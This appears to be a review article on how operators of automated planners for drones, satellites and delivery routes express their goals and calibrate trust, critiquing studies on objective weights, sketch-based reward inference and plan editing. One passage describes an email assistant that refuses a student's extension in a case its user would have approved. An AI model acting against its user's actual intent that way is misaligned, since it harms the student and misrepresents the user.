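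After each mission, participants rated their performance, their confidence and their satisfaction with the planner's plans from 1 to 5. Checkbox users rated their performance and confidence significantly higher than both other groups did. Radio-button users did not differ significantly from people with the fixed objective on either rating. Satisfaction with the plans did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

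Even with checkboxes, some people felt the planner was working against them. One wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things", and complained that much of the decision-making was hidden. This person could change all five priorities but still couldn't see why the planner responded as it did. A radio-button user similarly complained that the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle.

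### Did the operators trust the planner more?

Clare and colleagues conclude that letting operators change several objectives "can aid in developing this trust" between person and planner. They may be right, but they didn't ask anyone about trust. They inferred it from the other ratings and written comments. Their claim that trust fell after plans that seemed illogical to the operator is also an inference from these sources.

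The confidence that checkbox users reported may have been in their own work rather than in the planner. Satisfaction with the planner's plans is the closest of the three ratings to a judgement of the planner, and it did not differ between the groups.

Checkbox users also rated their own performance higher, but the mission results do not show that they did better. With ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement, so their impression may have been accurate. If it wasn't, the checkboxes raised their confidence without improving their performance, which could lead them to check the plans less than they should.

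Some of the statistical tests also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each participant completed two missions, and the tests on the ratings treated the 60 results as if they came from 60 different people. Two ratings from one person are likely to be similar, so the second adds less information than a rating from someone new. In the extreme case where everyone gave the same rating twice, there would be only 30 separate results, and the test statistic (χ² in a Kruskal–Wallis test) would shrink to 29/59 of its reported value. With three groups, p is about e^(−χ²/2). For the confidence ratings, χ² would therefore fall from 12.5 to 6.2, and p would rise from 0.002 to 0.046.

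| Measure | Reported χ² | Reported p | p if both results from each person were identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated performance | 15.8 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Confidence | 12.5 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| Updating unknown targets correctly | 10.4 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| Answering questions about the mission | 6.2 | 0.046 | 0.22 |

The correct values probably lie between the last two columns. The differences in self-rated performance and confidence remain significant even in the extreme case, though only barely for confidence. Clare and colleagues' conclusion that control improved situation awareness (the last two rows) is less certain. The advantage of checkboxes over radio buttons is also less certain. For confidence, its p-value would rise from 0.011 to about 0.08 in the extreme case.

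The groups also differed in their planners' objectives, not only in how much control they had. The fixed planner maximised the number of tasks assigned, weighted by priority, and tried to limit the time lost when vehicles switched tasks. It did not use the five quantities. Checkbox users may have felt more confident because their planner had a better objective, in which case they might have felt the same if someone else had ticked the boxes.

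### Is it control or the feeling of control?

People who set the weights in a planner's objective can get plans closer to what they want. They may also like the planner more simply because they have some control over it. Forecasting experiments offer evidence on which effect matters more, because researchers can precisely vary how much control participants have.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks in a maths test. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, and earned more for accurate predictions. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

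A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much participants could adjust the model. Among those who could not adjust it, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% of those limited to 5, and 68% of those limited to 2.

Someone who cared only about accuracy would have a reason to prefer an adjustable model, since they could correct it where they thought it was wrong and otherwise leave it alone. But with a limit of 2 percentiles, even perfect adjustments would reduce the model's average error of 17.5 percentiles by at most 2. If people wanted control to fix mistakes, clearly more of them should have chosen the adjustable model when the limit was five times as generous. The share who chose it was only 3 percentage points higher, a difference well within chance. This suggests that having some control mattered much more than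 what people could do with it.

Each participant saw only one limit, so people restricted to 2 percentiles had no larger limit to compare it with. They might have been more sensitive to the difference if they had seen both. Even the smallest limit gave participants real control, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do with a control that had no effect.

A supplementary experiment makes it less likely that control works by raising trust in the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people an algorithm's forecasts and others another person's forecasts. Letting people adjust the forecasts raised the share who accepted the algorithm's from 46% to 69%, and the share who accepted the other person's from 21% to 41%. People seem more willing to commit to almost any source of advice when they can adjust it.

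In their third main experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned people to a forecasting method and asked for ratings afterwards. People who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process than people who could not, but not significantly more confident in it. Clare and colleagues instead found higher confidence and no difference in satisfaction. One study asked about satisfaction with a process and the other about satisfaction with plans, but neither shows a general rise in goodwill that researchers could safely call trust.

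The same experiment has some better evidence about attitudes. After a first round of forecasts, people chose a method for a second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unadjusted, compared with 12% of those who had started without control. The comparison is imperfect because the people without control had seen the model's errors but had made no forecasts of their own, so they didn't know how large their own errors would be. After the second round, people who had started with control also rated the model more highly relative to themselves.

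### Later experiments on adjustable forecasts

Later studies have confirmed that people are more willing to use forecasts they can adjust. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles.

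The effect was much smaller when people chose between two advisers. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people did the student-ranking task and chose between forecasts from a model and equally accurate forecasts from another person. When they had to use the forecast unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the forecast raised that by 7 percentage points and raised their confidence in the predictions they submitted from 41 to 48 out of 100.

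That extra confidence was misplaced, because the adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants were also less likely to correct recommendations with the largest errors than those with smaller ones, and made smaller changes when they did. They had no feedback during the task to show them that their corrections were reducing accuracy.

Control can still improve results if it leads people to use a model they would otherwise reject. In Bohlen and colleagues' experiment, people who could only use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all often ignored them, and their predictions were off by 128 bicycles on average. The average error was 100 for people who saw the forecasts and could change them freely, and about 80 for the model alone. People who could change the forecasts would therefore have done better on average by using them unchanged.

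### Why forecasts are a limited guide to planners

Everyone who forecasts a test result wants the most accurate number, so adjusting a forecast can express only what someone believes, while changing a planner's weights can also express what they want. This kind of control is necessary even with an accurate planner, because someone has to specify how much risk the operator is willing to accept.

Small adjustments also affect forecasts and plans differently. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles changes it by only that much, but a small change in a weight may leave the plan unchanged or replace it entirely. In the earlier three-route example, the best route changes from A to B when the weight on risk passes 0.8. Operators therefore can't limit the damage from a bad setting just by keeping their changes small. Editing a finished route is more like adjusting a forecast.

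Choosing how a forecast is made is closer to setting a planner's objective, because the person acts before the result exists. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that letting people choose a forecasting model and its settings can make them more satisfied and less inclined to adjust the output afterwards. People are often good at avoiding the worst model, even though they don't always pick the best. If operators behave similarly, offering them a few sensible sets of objective weights could preserve much of the benefit of control.

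Clare and colleagues' radio-button group is a problem for the idea that feeling in control is enough to raise trust. These operators could change the objective and did so more than twice as often as checkbox users, yet they were not significantly more confident than operators who couldn't change it. Perhaps control raises confidence only when operators can express all their goals. But the complaints about the buttons suggest another explanation, that a restrictive control doesn't make people feel much in control.

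An experiment with pairs of operators could separate the two explanations. One member of each pair would set the planner's weights, and the other would use a planner that copied those weights but offered no controls. Both would need the same explicit orders, so that the weights one chose also suited the other. If both trusted their planners equally, the better objective would explain any rise in trust over a fixed planner. If the operator with controls trusted their planner more, having control would explain the difference.

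## How can an operator convey intent and check that the planner has it?

An operator can tell a planner what matters by setting weights with checkboxes or radio buttons. The table shows five other ways, using the example of an operator who sends a drone to search for a missing hiker.

| Way of stating intent | Example | What the planner still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a trade-off | Half speed, half safety | Which available route best fits that mix |
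| Ranking constraints | Keeping a battery reserve matters more than limiting speed | The route |
| Stating a property | Take no photos in the fog | Where and when to take the photos |
| Giving a command | Fly to the bridge, then photograph the north bank | Little except how to fly there |
| Sketching on a map | Draw around a valley and add "go inside" | The path and order of the search |

Researchers have tried most of these methods with users, but none of the experiments measured trust. They measured accuracy, workload, usability or alignment, which is how well the planner's objective matches what the operator wants.

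### Choosing among trade-offs

A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan improves on it for one goal without doing worse on another. Routes A, B and C in the earlier example are all Pareto optimal, because each faster route is also riskier. A planner can find a set of such plans and let the operator choose one.

Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, built four interfaces for choosing a robot's path. In three of them, users mixed the adverbs "quickly" (a short path), "stealthily" (out of enemies' sight) and "safely" (away from obstacles), and the map highlighted the path that best matched the mix. On the palette, users dragged coloured dabs together like paint. The sliders always added up to 100, and the prism was a triangle in which each point stood for a different mix. The fourth interface, waypoints, let users draw their own path and compare it with the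 best and worst of the planner's paths.

To find the matching plan, the software rescales each goal so that the best available plan scores 1 and the worst 0. It then treats the mix as a direction and picks the plan whose scores point closest to that direction. For routes A, B and C, an even mix of speed and safety selects B. Suppose the planner also finds route D, which is slightly faster but extremely risky.

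| Route | Time (minutes) | Risk | Speed and safety scores without D | Speed and safety scores with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 6 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.83, 0.80 |
| B | 34 | 1 | 0.60, 0.83 | 0.50, 0.97 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| D | 28 | 30 | – | 1.00, 0.00 |

The same even mix now selects A, although A, B and the operator haven't changed. D stretched the risk scale so far that A looks almost as safe as B. Operators therefore can't rely on a setting that worked on one map to work on the next, and need to check the highlighted path each time.

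In the user study, 24 people, nearly all of them students, followed written commands such as taking a path that was both quick and safe. Shaikh and Goodrich measured accuracy as the cosine similarity between the mix of goals in the command and the mix the participant chose, with 100% meaning that the proportions matched. Accuracy was at least 90% with the palette, sliders and prism, and did not differ significantly between them. Waypoints was less accurate and took longest. The palette and sliders caused less workload than the prism. Participants ranked the palette easiest to use and waypoints hardest.

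An accuracy of 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because the interface's starting setting, an even mix of all three adverbs, would already score 82% on a "quick and safe" command. A mix of 37% quickly, 26% stealthily and 37% safely would score 90%, even though the command didn't include stealth.

The study also gave participants the commands to convey, so it tested whether they could translate a command into a mix, not whether they could express their own preferences. Every command used the three adverbs, which put waypoints at a disadvantage. An operator who wanted the robot to pass a particular building could specify that with waypoints but not with the palette.

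The adverbs can also mislead. An operator might reasonably expect "safely" to cover enemies as well as obstacles. In an earlier version by Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues (*Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface*), the planner penalised being seen by three enemies no more than being seen by one. An operator who disagreed with that definition could not change it by mixing colours.

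### Ranking constraints

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype interface for supervising autonomous satellites. A neural network steers the satellite, and a safety filter changes any command that would break a constraint, such as keeping a minimum distance from other spacecraft. Operators can rank the constraints by dragging tiles, set their limits and switch some of them off. They can also state a preference for saving time or fuel, then choose among several predicted trajectories or substitute their own plan.

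Operators choose among neural networks that the team trained in advance with different priorities. The team had hoped to let operators reweight the mission's goals in real time, but that method was not mature enough.

Ranking goals is easier than choosing weights for them, but it tells the planner less. An operator who ranks battery charge above fuel use has not specified how much fuel one per cent of charge is worth. Hobbs and colleagues present only mock-ups and leave operator studies to future work, so it is too early to say whether operators would trust a planner more for following their ranking.

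### Stating properties or giving commands

An operator may know something the planner's model has no variable for. Singh, Miller and Reid (2021), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, tested whether people could work around such gaps. They gave 24 participants six surveillance tasks, each with a planner's route for several drones and news the planner could not take into account. In one task, fog covered two cells of the map. Participants could not tell the planner to avoid fog, but they could tell it not to take photos in those cells.

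For each task, participants wrote their own plan and then the instructions they would give the planner to produce it. The researchers translated the instructions by hand into linear temporal logic, a formal language for saying that something must always, eventually or never happen. The planner then made a new plan intended to follow the instructions.

Singh and colleagues scored the plans by awarding points for goals achieved and preferred orderings kept, and subtracting a point for each action. The new plans scored about 10% higher than the originals on average, and about 8% below the best possible score. Only nine of the 144 sets of instructions failed to improve the plan. Participants never saw the scoring formula, so some of the gap to the best score may reflect differences between their priorities and the formula's.

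The researchers classified 112 of the 144 responses as declarative (stating a property of the plan) and 32 as control (giving explicit commands). Stating a property leaves the planner more freedom, which can help. In the fog task, many participants planned to photograph the target from a spot three cells from the drone's next stop. Their instructions only ruled out certain cells, so the planner found a spot one cell from the next stop.

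That freedom can also make plans worse. In a task with an armed, hostile target, participants' own plans averaged 73.8 points, while the planner's versions averaged 70.7. The instructions had not controlled the drones as participants intended.

As the study went on, participants stated properties more often, and the planner's plans differed more from their own. On average, the planner left out 5.5 of the participant's actions in the first three tasks and 6.5 in the last three. Singh and colleagues warn that operators who don't understand such differences may lose trust in the planner and stop using it.

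The study gives little support to this plausible warning. Across all six tasks, plans made from properties were not significantly further from participants' own plans than plans made from commands were. The extra difference in the later tasks could be due entirely to the tasks themselves, which were not the same as the earlier ones. Participants also never saw the plans that resulted from their instructions, so the experiment could not have detected a loss of trust.

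Operators can also misjudge a plan by comparing it with the one they would have made. In the fog task, the planner's plan looked different because it was better. An operator could judge it more fairly by checking that it took no photos in the fog.

### Turning sketches and phrases into a reward

Search-and-rescue teams often describe what they want by referring to places. *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) describes software that turns these descriptions into a reward for each cell of a map, a number representing how valuable that cell is to search. A planner can then look for the flight path that collects the most reward.

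Operators draw areas on the map and attach phrases to them, such as "go north of" or "don't go inside". They can mark points to visit or avoid, and give priority to particular features. The software already has data on roads, trails, buildings, streams, bodies of water and tree cover. It calculates the reward for each cell as

reward = sum of (weight × strength) over all map features and phrases

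For a map feature, the strength is e^(−d/s), where d is the distance to the nearest example of that feature and s is the width of a cell. For example, the strength for trails is 1 on a trail and about 0.37 one cell away. For a phrase, the strength is the probability that the phrase describes the cell.

Suppose trails have a weight of 2 and "go north of the lake" has a weight of 1.5. A cell on a trail with an 80% chance of counting as north of the lake scores 2 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 3.2. A cell two cell-widths from the trail with a 10% chance scores 2 × 0.14 + 1.5 × 0.1, which is about 0.4.

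The operator never enters these weights. The software starts with an average guess of 0 for each map feature, 1.5 for each phrase and 6 for anything the operator has prioritised. It then adjusts the weights to fit the marked points, allowing a 10% chance that each mark is a mistake. Several "visit" points along trails will raise the weight on trails, even if the operator never mentions them. But if all those points are also beside streams, they can't show which feature the operator cared about.

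The software shows the result as circles on the map, with larger circles where the reward is higher. Operators can then correct their instructions and check the map again. One operator did this 17 times and still said they "might redo it".

Ray and colleagues tested the software with ten public-safety experts, who had a median of 13.5 years' experience. The scenario was a search for an overdue backpacker across about 39 square kilometres of wilderness. The experts' input ranged from one phrase, two priorities and six points from one expert to nine phrases, ten priorities and 190 points from another.

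The researchers compared their software with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from examples of good behaviour. The experts drew flight paths they considered suitable, and the algorithm looked for weights that would make a planner behave similarly. Some experts found drawing the paths hard, and one said it was difficult to choose a single path.

### The Sanneman and Shah alignment metric

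Ray and colleagues measured alignment with four tests from *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021). Sanneman and Shah had proposed the tests to check whether a person understands a robot's reward. Ray and colleagues used them to check whether the software had captured the person's intent, so a disagreement counted as the software's mistake rather than the person's.

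- **Free response:** The person names the features that matter and ranks them.
- **Feature ranking:** The person does the same from a list.
- **Preference elicitation:** The person chooses between pairs of paths, and the score is the share of choices that match the software's.
- **Best demonstration:** The person draws an ideal path. The score is 1 − (R* − R) ÷ R*, where R* is the reward of the best path by the software's reckoning and R is the reward of the person's path.

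The first two tests use the same formula:

alignment = items on both lists ÷ items on either list

The items are the features and every pairwise ranking between them. In Ray and colleagues' example, a person values trails above streams, and the software ranks trails first, streams second and woods third. Both lists contain trails, streams and "trails above streams", which makes three shared items. The software's list also has woods, "trails above woods" and "streams above woods". That makes six distinct items, so the score is 3/6 = 0.5.

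The formula can give very different mistakes the same score. If the software had left out woods but ranked streams above trails, the lists would share two of four items and the score would again be 0.5. Reversing someone's priorities is usually worse than adding a minor third one. Ray and colleagues also ranked features by the size of their weights and ignored the sign, so software that strongly avoided water could be counted as matching an operator who strongly wanted to search it.

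Testing behaviour as well helps to catch such errors. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that a factor analysis by Sanneman and Shah found two components, feature alignment and policy alignment. Feature alignment concerns what matters and how much, while policy alignment concerns the resulting behaviour. A planner can do well on one and badly on the other, because different weights can produce the same route.

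### What the rescue experts' results show

The table gives the average scores. Higher is better except for location error, a fifth measure that Ray and colleagues added.

| Measure | Sketches and phrases | Inverse reinforcement learning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free response | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.0098 |
| Feature ranking | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Preference elicitation | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Best demonstration | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.065 |
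| Location error | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |

Ray and colleagues reasonably conclude that their software aligned with operators at least as well as the alternative, but neither method aligned especially well. When people chose between two paths, the sketch-based software matched their choice 57% of the time. Guessing would have matched nearly half the time, or somewhat less if people often answered "unsure".

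The free-response scores were low partly because experts named features missing from the software's data, especially peaks and ridges. One expert named footprints. Rescuers have good reason to care about footprints, so their absence from the model is a gap between the planner's objective and the operator's intent, though Ray and colleagues treat the answer as a misunderstanding of the question.

The advantage in location error is hard to interpret. Experts rated 21 places from −1 (avoid) to 2 (important to visit), and Ray and colleagues divided each squared error by the variance, which measures the software's uncertainty about that place. An error of 2 counts as 0.04 if the variance is 100, but only 0.01 if it is 400. A method's error can therefore be lower just because its variance is higher. The researchers suggest that the difference may come from how the two methods handle uncertainty.

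The practical advantages are clearer. The sketch-based software took 1.7 seconds to infer the weights, compared with 14 seconds, and needed about 1.6% as many points from the operator. The experts gave it an average usability score of 73 out of 100, where 68 is about average for such systems. The lowest-scoring item was "I felt very confident using the system". This item was the study's closest measure of trust, but the experts had less than an hour of practice, which could explain their low confidence.

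No aircraft flew in that study, so it can't show whether better alignment leads to better searches. An earlier study, *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search* (Ray, Laouar and colleagues, 2023), simulated searches using instructions from five rescuers. Its system found the missing person in 58% of runs, compared with 39% for a standard method that visited the marked points and then swept the area in parallel lines. But the two methods also used different planners, so some or all of the improvement may have come from better search planning.

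### When the operator can't tell whether the planner understood

A planner can match the operator's intent without the operator knowing it. The fog plan did what participants wanted, but someone who saw only an unfamiliar route might have rejected it. An operator can also believe that a planner shares their intent when it doesn't. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* gives the example of an email assistant that refuses a student's request for an extension because its user has refused similar requests before. This time the student has a family emergency, and the user would have said yes. Before that refusal, the user could easily have believed that the assistant shared their priorities.

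The same work separates users' perception that a system understands what matters to them from their perception that its actions reflect what matters to them. Each correlated with trust at about 0.6.

Sanneman and Shah's path-choice test could show the gap between perceived and actual alignment if researchers asked the operator which path in each pair they want and which they expect the planner to choose. Suppose the operator expects the planner to choose the path they want in nine pairs out of ten, but it does so in only five. Perceived alignment would be 90% and actual alignment 50%. An operator who expected agreement in only two pairs would underestimate the planner's alignment.

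A planner could also help by pointing out what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave a robot demonstrations to correct its reward. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, their demonstrations led to a more accurate reward, provided that the learning method also weighted each demonstration separately, using an estimate of how rational the person was. When the robot only showed its behaviour, people often misidentified which feature was the problem. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload, and the study did not find the expected preference for it.

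Another option is to show people an alignment score. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) did this for people choosing between reward functions for a learning system. Their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96, and most said that the score, alone or with a visual display, helped them understand the reward functions. But the score requires a list of outcomes ranked by preference, and the study did not count the time needed to make one. If the list leaves out something the operator cares about, a high score could wrongly reassure them that the planner has their intent.

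## What happens to trust when people watch the search or try their own changes?

Even when a planner has the right objective, the operator needs some way to judge whether it searched well. The operator can watch the search or try to improve the plan. Liu and colleagues tested these methods in separate experiments in a January 2023 paper. People who watched the search trusted a poor planner almost as much as a good one. People who could change the routes were better at telling good planners from poor ones.

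### The electricians' routes

Participants judged routes for a company that sends electricians from a depot to its customers. Each customer needed a visit of a fixed length within a time window. The planner had to meet every time window and keep total distance as short as possible. Participants learned this goal in training, so the experiments tested their trust in the planner's search, not in its objective.

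No planner ran during the sessions. The researchers had computed the good planner's routes beforehand, then run the software again with an extra constraint to get routes that were 15% or 30% worse. All the planners appeared to take the same time, so nobody could judge one by its speed.

Participants saw a planner's routes for several problems, then rated their overall trust in it from 1 to 7. Because there is no correct rating for a planner whose routes are 30% too long, Liu and colleagues judged calibration by whether people trusted the better planners more and how many people rated a worse planner above a better one. By this standard, someone who rated three planners 7, 6 and 5 in the right order is well calibrated, even if they would happily have used the worst of them.

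### Watching the search

The first experiment had 28 participants, half of whom knew something about optimisation or vehicle routing. Each person judged the good planner and the 30% worse planner, both with and without a progress display. They saw four problems each time: two with 8 customers and 3 electricians, and two with 15 customers and 4 electricians. The display showed each better set of routes as the planner found it, next to a line chart of the falling distance.

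The display significantly raised trust in the poor planner (p = 0.0002) but hardly changed trust in the good one (p = 0.89), perhaps because people already rated it highly. The number of people who trusted the poor planner more than the good one rose from 5 of 28 without the display to 13 with it. Among experts, the number who made this mistake rose from one to six.

Some of the 13 may have trusted the two planners equally. Liu's (2019) doctoral thesis on the same experiments, *Effective User Interfaces for Human-in-the-loop Optimisation*, labels these counts "equal or better". Equal trust would still be badly calibrated when one planner's routes are 30% longer.

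When both planners had the display, only six people rated the poor planner's routes at least as good as the good planner's. So at least seven of the 13 people who trusted the poor planner at least as much as the good one thought its routes were worse. The display must have affected their trust in some way other than by making the routes look better.

Participants' comments suggest how watching the search affects trust. One said the line was "clearly dropping down, which convinces me that the solver is doing its work properly". In an earlier, informal test of a similar display with four people, Liu recorded that one person compared it to the spinning cursor that appears while a web page loads, and felt that the program was working. That feeling doesn't show that the result will be good, since the cursor also spins while a bad page loads.

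The chart's design may have contributed to the result. In pilot tests, people were quick to judge a planner by how steeply its line fell, so the researchers adjusted the vertical axis to make every line drop by about a third of the chart's height. This removed a misleading cue, but it also made the poor planner's progress look as impressive as the good planner's. Using the same scale for every planner might have had a different effect, though steepness would still have been a poor guide to quality.

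### What a falling cost leaves out

Suppose a search begins with routes that cost 140 and ends with routes that cost 112, and the best possible cost is 100. The operator sees a 20% improvement, but the final plan still costs 12% more than the best possible one. The table compares this search (A) with two others.

| Search | First cost | Final cost | Best possible cost | Improvement on the chart | Excess over the best |
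|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 112 | 100 | 20% | 12% |
| B | 140 | 112 | 112 | 20% | 0% |
| C | 105 | 100 | 100 | 5% | 0% |

A and B can produce identical charts, although B found the best plan and A did not. C also found the best plan, but its chart looks the least impressive because its first plan was already good. The charts don't show the best possible cost, so an operator can't work out the last column from them.

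Waiting for the line to go flat doesn't solve the problem. Many planners improve a plan by changing part of it and keeping any change that helps. Liu explains that such a search can stop at a local optimum, a plan that is better than all the similar plans it tried but worse than some very different one. The line for search A could stay at 112 for an hour even though a better plan exists.

A progress display can still help an operator decide when to stop waiting. In *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization* (Scott, Lesh and Klau, 2001), three experienced users watched progress reports from a planner working on delivery routes for 100 customers, and could stop each search at any point within two minutes. They stopped after just under a minute on average and got between 74% and 81% of the improvement that the full two minutes would have produced. Always stopping at 60 seconds would have got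 68%. These percentages are relative to the planner's two-minute result, not to the best possible routes.

Some planners can also calculate a lower bound, a cost that no plan can go below. If the planner in search A had proved that no plan could cost less than 98, the operator would know that a plan costing 112 was at most about 14% above the best. Liu and colleagues' participants had no lower bound, so their over-trust is evidence against showing progress alone, not against all visibility features.

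### Trying to beat the plan

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues divided 30 people into three groups of ten, with five experts in each. They added the planner whose routes were 15% worse because most people in the first experiment had easily recognised the 30% worse planner when they had no progress display. The 30% worse planner's routes may simply have looked messier, with more of them overlapping. Everyone judged all three planners on six problems each.

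One group could only look at the routes. A second group could drag a customer to a different place within an electrician's route or to a different electrician, and immediately see the new total distance. A bar chart recorded every version they tried, with red bars for versions that broke a constraint, and clicking a bar restored that version. The third group had all of this plus a button for each electrician that put that electrician's customers in the best order.

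Half of the people who could only look trusted the 15% worse planner more than the good one, but nobody with the button did. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with ten people per group (p = 0.03, Fisher's exact test). Compared with people who could only look, those with the button trusted the good planner significantly more and the 15% worse planner significantly less. All three groups gave the 30% worse planner low ratings.

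The chance to make changes lowered trust in the 15% worse planner, where less trust was warranted. This shows that control did not simply make people like whatever they were using. In the forecasting experiments described earlier, by contrast, people became more willing to use a forecast when they could adjust it.

The evidence for dragging alone is weaker. People who could drag customers trusted the good planner significantly more than the 15% worse one (p = 0.02), unlike people who could only look. But their trust in each planner did not differ significantly from that of either other group.

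When better routes existed, people who could make changes often found them. The table shows the average number of each planner's six plans that they improved.

| Planner | Dragging only | Dragging and the button |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 0.1 |
| 15% worse | 2.4 | 3 |
| 30% worse | 3.6 | 5 |

Most of the 20 people in these two groups said that trying changes could raise their trust in a good planner, usually because they had tried to find something better and failed. One of them said, "Verifying makes you confident. Confidence leads to trust."

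The button may also have helped as a signal. It lit up when an electrician's customers could be put in a better order and turned grey when they were already in the best one, so participants could learn that the planner had missed something before trying any changes themselves. Some of the improvement in calibration may have come from this signal, a visibility feature, rather than from control over the routes. A group that had the signal but could not edit the routes would have shown how much.

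The experiments also differed from real work in ways that could affect trust. Participants lost nothing if they trusted a bad planner, so they were not vulnerable in the way Lee and See's definition of trust requires. They also judged several planners in one session and could compare them, whereas an operator at work may have only one.

No group had both the progress display and the editing tools. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) summarises earlier work as suggesting that direct checking and trial and error help people calibrate their trust "in addition to visualizing intermediate solutions". If that summary refers to these experiments, it makes the two features sound complementary. Editing might correct the over-trust that a progress display causes, but people who had watched an impressive search might also try fewer changes.

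### How much a failed attempt shows

Finding a better route is stronger evidence about a planner than failing to find one. In the group with the button, people improved one of the good planner's 60 plans and about half of the 15% worse planner's. Suppose an operator thinks a planner is equally likely to be either of these and tries to improve one plan:

- If the attempt succeeds, the chance that it is the worse planner rises from 50% to 97%.
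- If the attempt fails, the chance that it is the good planner rises from 50% to only 66%.

Six failures on six different plans would raise that 66% to 98% if the attempts were independent. But an operator who is bad at routing might fail all six times with either planner, so the real figure would be lower.

Operators who improve a plan learn that the planner missed something, but not how much. When people in this group improved a plan, they shortened the 15% worse planner's routes by 7.7% on average and the 30% worse planner's by 10.5%. If the best route is 100 km, those changes cut 115 km to about 106 km and 130 km to about 116 km. So people who improved the 30% worse planner's route typically still had a longer route than the 15% worse planner would have given them. Similarly, an operator who lowers the cost in search A from 112 to 109 knows that the planner's result was at least 3 too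 high, but not that it was 12 too high.

### Plans too large to explore by hand

With 15 customers and 4 electricians, there are about 250 ways to move one customer to another place in the schedule. With 100 customers and 10 vehicles, there are about 10,800. Someone who tries a change every five seconds can try 60 in five minutes, roughly a quarter of the possible moves in the smaller problem and about 0.5% in the larger. Some improvements require moving two customers at once, and the larger problem has about 58 million such pairs of moves.

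People try the changes that look promising to them, so their results depend heavily on how well they can spot improvements. Scott and colleagues asked their three users to mark every customer who could be part of an improvement that involved moving two or three customers. Across ten schedules, 109 of the 1,000 customers qualified. The users found 16% of them on average, and about 15% of the customers they marked were correct, compared with 11% for random guessing. One user did slightly worse than guessing. When an operator can't see an improvement to a plan of this size, that is very weak evidence that none exists.

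The same users did better when they directed the planner's search by choosing which customers it could move. These focused searches improved 26.6% of the schedules that an unfocused search had failed to improve in two minutes. In a follow-up with two novices, the two often succeeded on different schedules, so a second person's attempt could provide useful extra evidence.

Other research suggests that people are quite good at simpler routing problems. *Interplay of Human and AI Solvers on a Planning Problem* (Ameri, Miloradović and colleagues) cites studies in which people drew routes for a single traveller. Their routes were within about 1% of the best for 10 to 20 stops, and within 11% for up to 120 stops. They would probably beat a 15-stop plan that was 5% too long, but might well fail to beat one with 120 stops. Time windows and multiple vehicles would make the task harder.

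Ameri and colleagues' experiment shows that people can sometimes expose a planner's failure on fairly large problems. Sixteen people had a few minutes to shorten existing plans for underwater vehicles that carried different sensors. On a problem with 21 tasks, their results did not differ significantly from the planner's, and some people beat it. The planner kept returning plans with almost the same cost, apparently because it was stuck at a local optimum. When it started from the people's plans, the median cost of its plans fell from 54,000 to 49,000.

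Restarting the planner from the operator's version can therefore be a better test than checking only whether that version is an improvement. In another of the experiment's problems, some of the best final plans came from human plans that broke the rules. An operator who saw only the broken rule might have abandoned a good idea. Liu and colleagues' button couldn't turn many such ideas into good plans, because it reordered one electrician's customers and never moved a customer to another electrician.

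These studies show what operators could learn by trying changes, but neither measured trust, so they don't show whether operators would adjust their trust to match.

### When the operator's plan is better by a different standard

An operator may also prefer their own plan because the planner had the wrong objective or constraints. In *Human Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Over-Constrained Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems* (Gupta, Borst and Mulder, 2022), 16 students and staff worked on drone-delivery problems in which no plan could meet every constraint, so they had to decide which ones to break. The drones had limited batteries, and only a few could land at the depot at once.

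People's choices depended on what the drones were carrying. With medical supplies, they tried to serve every customer, even if a drone ran out of power and never returned. With coffee beans, they put more weight on getting the drones back and left some customers without a delivery. Nobody had told them to make this distinction. If a drone was going to run out of power, some people arranged for that to happen on its last leg, so it would land near the depot and be easier to collect.

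A planner that must never let a battery run out could not return the plan people preferred for medical supplies, however well it searched. In Liu and colleagues' interface, a red bar marked any plan that broke a constraint. An operator who broke a constraint for a good reason would see their plan marked as a failure but think it was better than the planner's.

Operators can often tell whether a failure lies in the search or the objective by scoring their own plan with the planner's objective. Suppose the planner returns routes that score 112, where lower is better. If the operator's version scores 109 and meets every constraint, the search missed a better plan. If it scores 118 and the operator prefers it because an electrician reaches a hospital sooner, the search may have found the best plan under its objective, but the objective left out the hospital's urgency.

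When the objective is wrong, the operator has to change it or add a constraint. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* describes methods that use language models to turn vague requests into formal constraints, which might help people who can't write formal constraints themselves. The operator would still have to check that the new constraint matches their intent.

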